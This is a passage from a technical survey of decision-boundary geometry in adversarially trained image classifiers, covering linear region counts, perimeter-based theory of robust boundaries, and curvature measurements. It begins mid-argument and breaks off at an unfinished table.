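These experiments are weak evidence against the common budgets. All but 132 of the 26,608 points are at least 1.375 from their images, nearly three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. That budget is also below the researchers' own limit of 0.578. Their argument is stronger for larger perturbations, or for the l-infinity box if it contains the projected points.

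### Counting flat pieces

Researchers can also count linear regions, the small regions within which a network built from ReLUs (the common piecewise linear units) is exactly linear. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decision boundary of a two-class network is flat within each region, so it can bend only where it crosses from one region into another. The paper's program computes every region on a two-dimensional slice of image space.

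The number of regions depends heavily on the network's design. On the same slice through MNIST images, a fully connected network had 318 regions, while a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, had 8,814 despite having slightly fewer weights. A fair comparison of robust and standard networks therefore has to use the same design for both.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* compares networks by counting the regions along a line from a test image to a slightly altered version of it. The table gives the median ratio of the standard network's count to the robust network's, so a number above 1 means the robust network had fewer regions. PGD here means ordinary adversarial training. DiffAI trains on a guaranteed upper bound for the loss over the whole box instead of on the result of an attack.

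| Dataset and direction | Standard / PGD-trained | Standard / DiffAI-trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack direction | 1.48 | 3.37 |
| CIFAR-10, random direction | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| MNIST, attack direction | 0.88 | 3.05 |
| MNIST, random direction | 0.80 | 2.50 |

The paper concludes that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. This fits all the CIFAR-10 results and the DiffAI results on MNIST, but on MNIST the lines crossed more regions in the PGD-trained network than in the standard one.

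Region counts are also an insensitive measure of how complicated a task is. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports an experiment in which a network with 96 units memorised MNIST digits, some of them with random labels. Random labels should require a much more intricate boundary, but the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units and rose only slightly as the network memorised more examples.

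### Where the regions go

A network can have fewer regions near the images without having fewer at the boundary. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked both counts during very long training runs without adversarial examples. They placed a small frame of points around each image, passed it through the network, and counted the units that switched on for some points of the frame but not for others. Each such unit has a crease that cuts through the neighbourhood of the image. They call this count the local complexity.

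Local complexity usually fell, rose while the network fitted its training images, and then fell again. During the second fall, the networks became more resistant to PGD attacks. In slices through three MNIST images, the creases moved away from the images and concentrated around the decision boundary, so the network's scores became smoother near the images and less smooth near the boundary.

This could give the boundary more facets, but a crease adds a facet only if it crosses the boundary. Creases that run alongside the boundary let the scores change steeply from one class to the other without bending it. Settling this would require counting the regions that the boundary itself passes through, in robust and standard networks of the same design.

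*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) offers a partial explanation of why creases and robustness are related. It measures the average density of creases near the data after shifting each unit's threshold by a small random amount. A unit's crease is more likely to fall nearby if the unit's input changes quickly as the image changes, so a low density of creases limits how steep the network's scores can be on average. This limit also depends on how strongly later layers can amplify a change, which varies during training, so Patel and Montúfar say that their bound may not fully explain what happens in practice. The bound also applies to the slope of the scores, not the shape of the boundary, which can be flat even when the scores are steep.

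The claim that ordinary training eventually produces robustness should be treated with some caution. On CIFAR-10, Humayun and colleagues report that one network's accuracy under PGD attack rose almost to its test accuracy after 200,000 training steps, whereas the standard network in the RobustBench table has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. One likely reason for the difference is batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Humayun and colleagues left it out, and found that adding it prevented or greatly delayed the gain in robustness. PGD may also overstate the gain, because it follows the slope of the loss and can miss nearby adversarial examples where the loss is almost flat.

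Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, address this last worry by using AutoAttack, and still find that robustness rises as local complexity falls. They link both changes to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. They explain this with the margin formula for a linear classifier, which also gives the distance from a unit's input to its crease. If one entry of the input is enormous, every unit that gives that entry enough weight has its crease far from the input.

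To test whether the link is causal, the researchers set the four largest activations in a small image network to zero. Local complexity rose from 47.6 to 62.0, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random activations barely changed either number. This supports a causal link, but zeroing the largest activations also lowered ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, so some of the lost robustness may come from general damage to the network.

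### Networks with fewer classes

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network is more robust when it has fewer classes, and so fewer boundaries to place. They picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as airplane, and adversarially trained networks of the same design with between two and ten labels. In the airplane case, the two-label network only had to separate airplanes from everything else, while the ten-label network had to tell all the classes apart. An attack counted as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class, so confusing cats with dogs did not count against the ten-label network. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

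Networks with four or two labels were clearly more robust than those with ten, but going from ten labels to six made little difference. Under standard training, by contrast, networks with more labels did slightly better on the same two-way task.

This fits Mądry and colleagues' argument that robust boundaries use more of a network's capacity, since a network with only one boundary to place can use all its weights for it. But the two-label network was also trained on the same task it was tested on. During training, attacks on the ten-label network would often have pushed a cat towards the dog region, and learning to resist those attacks does nothing to protect the boundary around airplanes. Qian and colleagues did not measure the shape of any boundary, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

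They also combined ten two-label networks, one per class, into a single ten-class classifier. With the common ResNet-18 design and an l2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 61.5% to 63.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.0% to 86.9%. The combined classifier has about ten times as many weights, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because ResNet-50, a larger single network, reached only 61.2% under the same attack.

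## Does adversarial training favour shorter boundaries?

Keeping a boundary away from every image can force it to bend, as in the three-point example. But any stretch of boundary close to data exposes that data to attack, which is a reason to keep the boundary short. For two classes, this penalty has an exact formula.

### The cost of a boundary near data

Suppose a classifier gives label 1 to every input in a region A and label 0 to all others. Its ordinary risk is the probability that it mislabels a random input. Its adversarial risk is the probability that some perturbation smaller than ε makes it mislabel the input. This equals one minus the true robust accuracy.

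Consider an input of class 0. If it is inside A, the classifier already mislabels it, and this counts towards the ordinary risk. If it is outside A but less than ε away, the classifier labels it correctly but an attacker can push it across the boundary. The same reasoning applies to class 1 with inside and outside swapped. Therefore

adversarial risk = ordinary risk + P(class 0, outside A, within ε of A) + P(class 1, inside A, within ε of the outside)

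The last two terms measure how much correctly classified data lies within ε of the boundary, with one term for each side. Misclassified data is left out because the ordinary risk already counts it. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved this identity for any region, any distribution of data and any measure of distance. They call the sum of these two terms, divided by ε, a nonlocal perimeter.

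The same counting works with more classes. The bands contain about one test image in five for the best network on RobustBench, and every correctly labelled image for the standard network. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the robust boundary is shorter or just further from the images.

When ε is small, each band is a thin strip. The outer strip contains about ε times the boundary's length times the density of class 0, and the inner strip contains about ε times the length times the density of class 1. Their sum is about ε times the density-weighted perimeter, which weights each stretch of boundary by the total data density there.

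For example, imagine that data is spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and both classes are equally common near the boundary. If the boundary runs straight across and ε is 0.01, the band on each side of it covers 1% of the square. Half the data in each band counts towards the penalty, so the penalty is 1%. A zigzag boundary with 45-degree slopes is 1.41 times as long, so its penalty is 41% larger, ignoring small corrections at the corners.

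This calculation only works if the teeth of the zigzag are much larger than ε. If they are a tenth of ε high, the outer edges of the bands are almost straight, and the penalty is only about 5% higher than for a straight boundary, even though the zigzag is still 1.41 times as long. So the penalty does little to make adversarial training remove ripples much smaller than ε.

The direction of the boundary also matters if the budget limits the change to each pixel value. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula which implies that the penalty on each flat piece is proportional to the sum of the absolute entries of its unit normal, the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the piece. This sum is 1 for a horizontal line and 1.41 for a line at 45 degrees, so the penalty on the zigzag is now twice that on the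 horizontal line.

However, under the l-infinity budgets common in image research, a straight diagonal line has the same penalty as a staircase of horizontal and vertical steps between the same two points. The staircase is 1.41 times as long, but its penalty per unit of length is smaller by the same factor. A small penalty therefore doesn't always mean a straight boundary.

### Choosing between equally accurate boundaries

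The Bayes classifier gives each input its more likely class, which minimises ordinary risk. If the two classes are equally likely throughout some region, the boundary can take any route through it without changing that risk. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Bungert and Stinson (2022) proved that, as ε shrinks to zero, sequences of optimal classifiers for adversarial training have limits with the smallest density-weighted perimeter among the Bayes classifiers. The theorem needs a mild condition, which holds if the boundary with the smallest perimeter is smooth enough.

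The selected boundary need not have the shortest unweighted length. A boundary twice as long as another has a smaller weighted perimeter if the data density along it is a third as high.

Lunk and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on a two-dimensional toy dataset where the Bayes classifier is not unique in a central region. Standard training fitted the individual training points in that region and produced a boundary that oscillated wildly. Adversarial training produced a much shorter boundary, parts of which ran parallel to the axes.

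Lunk and colleagues also extend the selection result from arbitrary regions to neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on finite samples. The number of examples and hidden units must grow while the budget and a penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. The networks then approach an optimal classifier that minimises the average steepness of its scores plus a measure of the weights it needs. Average steepness depends on the lengths of all the score's contour lines, not just the decision boundary. The theorem's training objective is identical to that of adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

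### How far the boundary moves

The Bayes boundary is often unique, because one class becomes steadily more common than the other as we move away from it. Any shorter robust boundary then loses some ordinary accuracy. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved limits on how far the boundary moves, measured by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other. This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, or a constant times ε if it is smooth.

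We can see where the square root comes from by rounding off a right-angled corner with an arc of radius r. This shortens the boundary by 0.43r, which reduces the adversarial error by about 0.43εr if the density along the boundary is 1. But the classifier mislabels a sliver near the tip, whose area grows as r². The extra error per unit of area grows with the distance from the Bayes boundary, so the total added error grows as r³. In Morris and colleagues' simplified example, it is about 0.019r³. The net reduction in error is largest when r is about 2.7√ε, which moves the tip back by about 1.1√ε. For ε = 0.01, the tip moves 0.11, or eleven times ε.

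There is less to gain from shortening a smooth boundary. If the Bayes boundary is a circle of radius 1, shrinking it by r removes 2πεr of error by making the boundary shorter, but adds about πr² by moving it away from the Bayes boundary. The best choice is r = ε, which is only 0.01 here. For a circle of radius R, the best choice is r = ε/R, so tighter bends move further.

García Trillos and Murray (2022) derived equations for how an optimal robust boundary moves as the attacker's budget increases. Morris and colleagues describe this motion as a curvature flow, in which a boundary moves at a speed that depends on how it bends. This is a fairly direct argument that robustness smooths the optimal boundary.

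Morris and Murray (2024) had already proved in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that the robust region approaches the Bayes region, but they could only guarantee a rate of ε^(1/(d+2)), where ε is the budget and d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.5, that factor is 0.9998, which guarantees almost no convergence. The exponents in the new result do not depend on d.

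Morris and colleagues follow Nakkiran in attributing linear classifiers' loss of accuracy to the rigidity of the linear family rather than to adversarial training itself. If so, robustness can require a richer family of classifiers, even though adversarial training then selects a fairly short boundary from that family.

The theorem compares the robust boundary with the Bayes boundary, not with a standard network's boundary. If the Bayes boundary is intricate, the robust boundary must follow it except in its finest details. A standard network that misses those details could have a simpler boundary than either.

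### Can an optimal robust boundary have corners?

Bungert and colleagues proved that, for l2 distances and any positive budget, at least one optimal robust classifier has a boundary whose tangent direction changes continuously, so it has no corners. This holds even if the Bayes boundary is jagged or the data are a finite set of points.

Part of the proof expands the region A by ε and then shrinks the result by ε. This fills any crevice too narrow for a ball of radius ε. Inputs of class 0 in the crevice were already within ε of A, so an attacker could already change their labels. Filling the crevice therefore puts no further inputs at risk, so the adversarial risk cannot rise. Shrinking A first and then expanding it removes narrow spikes in the same way.

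It follows that some optimal boundary has no crevices that bend more sharply than a circle of radius ε, and some optimal boundary has no spikes that do. A single optimal boundary may not have both properties. In one of Bungert and colleagues' examples, the largest ball that can touch every point of the boundary from both sides has a radius of only 0.41ε.

The existence of one smooth optimum doesn't rule out others with corners. In the 2025 talk *Regularity guarantees for adversarially robust learning*, Morris announced a stronger result, that if the data have a continuous and bounded density, corners and cusps are suboptimal, and the boundary's curvature exists everywhere and varies continuously. Morris described this as current work, and Morris and colleagues still wrote in their October 2026 paper that the smoothness of optimal robust boundaries is not well understood in general, so it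 is safer to treat the stronger result as provisional.

More can be computed explicitly in one dimension, where a boundary is a set of thresholds. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a procedure that finds every optimal robust classifier for a family of one-dimensional distributions. Certain kinds of regularity improve as the perturbation budget increases, and in many of the paper's examples the robust boundary stays near the Bayes boundary.

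### Which wiggles are worth keeping?

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) works out how much detail a robust classifier should keep. Suppose class 1 is usually more common along some line, but class 0 is slightly more common on a stretch of width h. A classifier that follows this change needs a boundary there, which leaves an amount of data proportional to ε open to attack. A classifier that ignores the change makes more errors on the stretch. If the class probabilities change at a limited rate, they can differ there by at most an amount proportional to h, so ignoring the stretch adds error at most proportional to h × h = h².

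Ignoring the stretch therefore gives a lower adversarial loss when h is less than about √ε. With a budget of 0.01, this means erasing details up to roughly 0.1 wide, ten times the budget. For class probabilities with smoothness β, the threshold is ε^(1/(β+1)), and the case above is β = 1.

Zhang and colleagues use this argument to find the lowest excess risk that any learning method can guarantee in the worst case, where excess risk is adversarial risk minus the Bayes classifier's ordinary risk. This lowest excess risk is the sum of a term that falls as the number of examples n grows and a term that depends on the attack. The attack term remains even if the learner knows the data distribution perfectly. It is proportional to ε when little data lies where the classes are almost tied. It is larger when more data lies there, because it is then proportional to a smaller power of ε. For β = 1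 and a moderate amount of nearly tied data, it is proportional to ε^0.75.

Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict even without any limit on the classifier's complexity. In a one-dimensional example with n training examples and ε = 1/√n, the best adversarial excess risk shrinks as n^(−3/8). If the method must also achieve the best possible rate on unaltered inputs, the adversarial excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/3). With a million examples, that makes it about 1.8 times as large, ignoring constants. The method that attains the n^(−3/8) rate uses more smoothing.

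Zhang and colleagues tested their method on problems with very few inputs. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and three measurements per case, its average error across a range of attack sizes was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a neural network trained against PGD.

### How far this carries to image networks

The sample sizes in these theorems are far larger than any image dataset could provide. Morris and colleagues' result for finite data requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. With d = 3,072 dimensions and a budget of ε = 0.5, this is around 10^1387, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In Zhang and colleagues' worst case, with the same smoothness as in the example above, halving the data term in 3,072 dimensions takes about 10^617 times as many examples. Lunk and colleagues avoid this exponential requirement, but their result covers only networks with one hidden layer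 and holds in the limit rather than for a given dataset.

The constant in Morris and colleagues' bound for smooth boundaries is also a problem, because it typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the rest of the constant were 1, the bound for a budget of 0.5 would be 1,536. The longest diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is only 55, so the bound would allow the robust boundary to be anywhere in the cube.

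In many dimensions, even approximating the band by the boundary's perimeter can fail. If a boundary curves away from the band's outer edge with curvature κ in all of its 3,071 directions, that edge is (1 + κε)^3071 times as large as the boundary. For κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, that is a factor of about 4.5 million. Bends in opposite directions can cancel, and the data may not fill the band evenly. But the approximation can fail even when the budget ε is small compared with the radius of every individual bend.

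The results also cover only the two-class case. With ten classes, several regions can meet at a junction, and Morris and colleagues leave the geometry of these junctions to later work.

For photographs, the most important assumption is probably that data of one class or the other exists everywhere. Bungert and Stinson need this assumption to obtain a perimeter, and Lunk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also make it. But the classes in image datasets have gaps between them. Even for the closest two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes that Kienitz and colleagues found, l2 balls of radius 0.5 around the images are 1.75 apart. The part of the boundary in such a gap incurs no penalty from the training images, whatever its shape.

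Bungert and colleagues illustrate this with a finite set of points surrounded by balls of radius ε. If the balls of different classes don't overlap, the smallest optimal region for class 1 is the union of the balls around class 1 points, and the largest is everything outside the balls around class 0 points. Every region between these two also has zero adversarial risk on those points, whether its boundary is smooth or extremely wiggly.

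The penalty can even make a boundary longer. In the three-point example with a budget of 0.5, the straight line lets an attacker change all three labels. The tent-shaped boundary is 2.7 times as long between x = −1 and x = 1, but its penalty is zero. Bungert and colleagues observe the same thing in a drawing like Mądry and colleagues', where the winding robust boundary has a smaller nonlocal perimeter than the straight one. Adversarial training shortens boundaries where the classes overlap, but only pushes them away from the data where the classes are far apart.

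The training images of CIFAR-10 are much closer to the second situation. Adversarial training still has some effect on the boundary there, because trained networks do not reach zero penalty. Yang and colleagues' network, for example, misclassified about 7% of its training images under attack. Where the boundary is already clear of the training images, its shape depends on the network's design and on which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

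## Are the boundaries of robust networks flatter?

Theory doesn't determine the shape of a robust boundary when the classes are far apart, as they are in CIFAR-10, so we need to measure trained networks. An early comparison from 2018 mostly measured the training loss surface rather than the decision boundary.

### The loss surface before and after adversarial training

If we fix a network's weights, the loss depends only on the input image's 3,072 pixel values, and the graph of this function is the loss surface. The Hessian, a 3,072 × 3,072 table of second derivatives, describes how this surface bends at an image. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which the slope of the loss changes along 3,072 orthogonal directions. If they are all zero, the loss is close to linear near that image.

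Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared these eigenvalues before and after adversarial training. They started with ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained the same networks further on adversarial examples, which helped isolate the effect of those examples. The exact second derivatives of a piecewise linear network's scores are zero almost everywhere, so the researchers compared slopes at points a short distance apart, which captures the changes in slope where linear regions meet.

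On average over 100 test images, the original networks had a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Adversarial training greatly reduced the large ones. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network under different attacks with a budget of 4/255 fits this result.

| | One-step attack | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
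| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

A one-step attack uses only the slope at the original image. In the original network, the slope changes quickly, so an attack that recomputes it 20 times lowers accuracy far more. In the robust network, the slope hardly changes along the attack's path, and the extra steps lower accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

The researchers also drew random slices through the decision boundary. After adversarial training, the boundary looked flatter and further from the image. These drawings show the boundary itself, but only on a few planes.

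### How curvature limits the margin

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive a bound that links the curvature of the loss to robustness. Suppose a two-class network misclassifies an image once its loss rises by c. Let g be the slope of the loss at the image and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the loss is well approximated by a quadratic function, a perturbation of length α raises it by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². An attack succeeds only if the rise is at least c, so the margin is at least

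(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this lower bound is 1 when the curvature is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. The upper bound has the same form, but replaces ‖g‖ with the component of the slope in the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal if the slope points exactly in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the slope and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

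So lower curvature means a larger margin if the slope and the current loss stay the same. Adversarial training can change all three, so we can't tell from the bound alone how much of the gain comes from curvature.

### Penalising curvature directly

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have it without using adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the training loss:

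‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss, h is a small distance, and z is a direction based on whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss. The penalty is large if the slope changes over a short step in that direction. It uses a single direction because measuring the curvature in all 3,072 would be slow and only a few have high curvature.

They trained standard CIFAR-10 networks for 20 more epochs with this penalty. The table compares accuracy under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues.

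| | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, plain images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with perturbations of up to 12/255, CURE raised accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. The gains probably don't come from making gradients useless to an attacker. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients lowered it even less.

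This is good evidence that reducing the curvature of the loss produces much of the robustness that adversarial training does, though not all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from effects that a quadratic approximation misses, or from poorly chosen settings.

Later work controls curvature through the network's design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions that curve gently largely prevent robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls behind that on training images. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a limit on how fast the slope of a network's scores can change. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, this limit is the sum of the limits for the individual layers, so penalising it during training takes little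 computation.

### Why a flat loss surface is not a flat boundary

Let F be the difference between the scores of two classes, so the boundary is where F = 0. Multiplying F by any positive function of the image changes the loss, but it doesn't change the sign of F anywhere, so the boundary and all the labels stay the same.

For example, a linear classifier's boundary is flat, but with the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), the loss surface at the boundary has a curvature of ‖w‖²/4 in the direction of the weights w. Multiplying the weights and the constant b by ten makes this curvature 100 times as large without moving the boundary. Conversely, if a classifier's boundary is a circle, multiplying F by 0.01 makes the loss surface almost flat but leaves the boundary unchanged.

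In a two-class network, the gradient of the loss at the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loss curves most in a direction close to the gradient, especially in the robust network. The largest eigenvalue therefore mostly measures how the loss steepens or levels off on the way to the boundary, while the boundary's own curvature depends on how the loss curves in directions along it.

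Boundary thickness has a similar limitation. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna et al., 2020) measures it along a line from an image to an adversarial version of that image. The thickness is the average length of the part of the line where the difference between the network's probabilities for the two labels lies between two chosen values, such as 0 and 0.75.

For a linear classifier, these two values give a thickness of 1.95/‖w‖. Multiplying the weights and b by ten therefore makes the boundary ten times thinner without moving it. Thickness may still be useful for predicting robustness. In adversarially trained networks, five common adjustments, including early stopping and penalties on large weights, all made the boundary thicker and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. But thickness measures how gradually the probabilities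 change across the boundary, not whether the boundary bends.

### The shape operator

We can measure the boundary's own curvature by tracking how its unit normal changes direction from point to point. On a flat boundary, the normal stays the same. The shape operator is the linear map that takes each direction along the boundary to the rate at which the normal tilts as we move in that direction. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.

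For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is, up to a choice of sign,

vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where ∇F is the slope of F and H is now the Hessian of F rather than of the loss. This formula passes the test that the loss surface failed. If we multiply F by a positive function a, both the top and the bottom are multiplied by the value of a at that point. The extra terms in the Hessian contain either F or the slope of F along v, and both are zero on the boundary. The factor a cancels, so the result depends only on the boundary.

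We can check the formula on a sphere of radius r, which is the set of points where F = x·x − r² is zero. The gradient of F is 2x, which has length 2r on the sphere, and vᵀHv = 2 for every unit vector v. The formula therefore gives 2/(2r) = 1/r for every principal curvature, which is the correct value for a sphere.

The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary we view it from. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward" towards the image, which could mean two things. But they add that the boundary point closest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the image. This limit applies to a boundary that curves around the image, so that is what positive curvature means here. Negative curvature means that the region of the wrong class bulges towards the image.

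The limit follows from a short calculation. Let m be the margin and κ the curvature at the closest point. If we move a short distance s sideways, a boundary that wraps around the image comes closer by about κs²/2, and its squared distance from the image becomes about

m² + s²(1 − κm)

If κm were greater than 1, this would be less than m², and the original point would not have been the closest.

### What standard networks look like

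*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small standard CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images. The boundaries were almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Negative curvature outweighed positive, so on balance the wrong class's region bulged towards the image.

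The curved directions were similar for different images. The researchers collected 200 of them and calculated what share of a perturbation's length lay within the space they span. The share was 0.25 for random perturbations, as expected for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions, but 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other for adversarial perturbations. The network is therefore most sensitive to changes in the directions in which the boundary bends.

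If a network's decision boundary wraps around many images in the same directions, a single perturbation can change the labels of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, setting every margin to 1 for simplicity. For example, if the curvature is at least 0.25 across 100 shared dimensions, their theorem gives a perturbation of length 3 that changes at least 90% of the labels. Sideways perturbations work because a boundary that wraps around an image is closer in those directions than a flat one would be.

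### Measurements on robust networks

Paiton and colleagues used the shape operator to compare the boundary curvature of two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 0.5. Both networks used ELUs, which curve smoothly, because the boundary of a ReLU network is flat except at its creases. Replacing ReLUs with ELUs had little effect on accuracy.

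The researchers chose 50 test images, five from each class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for ten orthogonal directions in which the boundary was as close as possible and measured its curvature where each direction met it. They also measured the boundary between pairs of test images.

The robust network's boundary was flatter both near the adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was greater near the adversarial examples, where both networks' boundaries also had higher average curvature. Every boundary point had some positive and some negative principal curvatures. The standard network's average curvature near the images tended to be more negative than the robust network's, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' earlier result.

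Paiton and colleagues then measured curvature within smaller subspaces by restricting the shape operator to them. In random subspaces, the boundary had little curvature and the two networks differed only slightly. In the adversarial subspaces, spanned by the directions in which the boundary is close, both the curvature and the difference between the networks were much larger. This makes sense if a standard boundary is already flat in most directions, because a random subspace then mostly misses the few curved ones and there is little for adversarial training to flatten.

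A smaller test with WideResNet-70, using ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely the same results. The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did. However, each CIFAR-10 comparison used only one trained network of each kind, and the researchers checked for variation between training runs only on MNIST.

Curvature was lower overall on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the robust MNIST network had more curvature within its adversarial subspaces than the robust CIFAR-10 network did. Adversarial directions were also harder to find on MNIST, because many pixel values are already at the limit of the allowed range. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the MNIST images, but 50 for every CIFAR-10 image.

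### Were the earlier formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier papers used incorrect formulas for boundary curvature. They measured the average error of several formulas on spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10. Their own formula was correct up to rounding error.

One formula they criticise comes from Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, a study of networks with random weights. It takes the eigenvalues of

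PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ

where n is the normal and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by P removes whatever part of an arrow points along the normal. In d dimensions this matrix has d eigenvalues, but the boundary has only d − 1 principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the normal direction and is always zero.

On a sphere of radius r, the other d − 1 eigenvalues are exactly 1/r. The extra eigenvalue is zero instead of 1/r, so the average error over all d eigenvalues is 1/(dr). This is 5 for a radius of 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.01 for a radius of 10 in ten dimensions. All nine errors that Paiton and colleagues list for this formula match 1/(dr). The formula is therefore right along the surface, and Poole and colleagues count only d − 1 curvatures. On CIFAR-10, including the extra zero would change the average curvature by one part in 3,072.

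The other formula appears in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis and in Fawzi and colleagues' 2017 paper. It uses ∇F in place of the normal n without first scaling it to length 1, so P doesn't remove the normal direction properly. This mistake doesn't explain the size of the errors that Paiton and colleagues list. For a radius of 10 in ten dimensions, the printed formula gives an average error of about 1,600, but they list 150,000. All nine of their figures instead match a calculation in which a program subtracts the single number ∇F·∇F from every entry of the identity matrix.

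The missing scaling may be only a misprint. Fawzi and colleagues describe P as the projection onto the directions along the boundary, and they count only the nonzero eigenvalues as principal curvatures. Without their code, we can't be sure they calculated the curvatures correctly.

Paiton and colleagues' printed derivation also uses the wrong mixed second derivative in one term, which makes a matrix asymmetric when it should be symmetric. Their sphere test can't detect this error, because the mixed second derivatives of a sphere are all zero. The error has no effect if one coordinate axis points along the normal, and the paper recommends rotating the axes for numerical stability. With that choice of axes, their formula gives the same curvatures as Poole and colleagues' formula without the extra zero. The disagreement over formulas is therefore not a strong reason to distrust the older or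 newer boundary measurements.

### Flatter, or only further away?

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, so its curvature could be lower because of the larger scale, with no change in shape.

Paiton and colleagues list how many images remain correctly classified at various perturbation lengths. These figures imply a median margin of about 0.11 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.84 for the robust one. Simply enlarging the standard boundary to fit the robust network's margin would reduce its curvature to about 13% of the original, so only a larger reduction would show that the shape itself is flatter.

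Some of the fall in positive curvature is unavoidable, because positive curvature at the closest boundary point can't exceed one divided by the margin. At the median margins, this limit is about 9 for the standard network and 1.2 for the robust one. Negative curvature has no such limit, since a sharp spike in the boundary can point toward an image from any distance.

Existing theory already uses the product of curvature and margin, which doesn't depend on scale. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) consider an attacker who can only use perturbations from a randomly chosen subspace. They define curvature by the largest balls that fit against the boundary on either side. If the subspace has a tenth of the dimensions and curvature times margin is below about 0.02, their theorem shows that the attacker needs a perturbation about √10, or 3.2, times as long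 as the margin. A boundary ten times further away would need a tenth of the curvature to meet the same condition. The 2017 theorem on universal perturbations also removes scale, by setting every margin to 1.

None of these studies compares robust and standard networks by curvature times margin. Paiton and colleagues measured both the distance to each boundary point and the curvature there, but they report the two separately. The product matters for their MNIST results because margins are much larger there than on CIFAR-10, so the robust MNIST network's higher curvature in adversarial subspaces is an even greater difference in shape than the raw curvature values suggest.

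Some indirect evidence doesn't depend on scale. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) ran DeepFool on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. DeepFool relies on linear approximations, so it needs fewer steps when the scores are closer to linear. Scaling all distances equally would not change the number of steps.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Median steps | Most steps | l2 length of perturbation |
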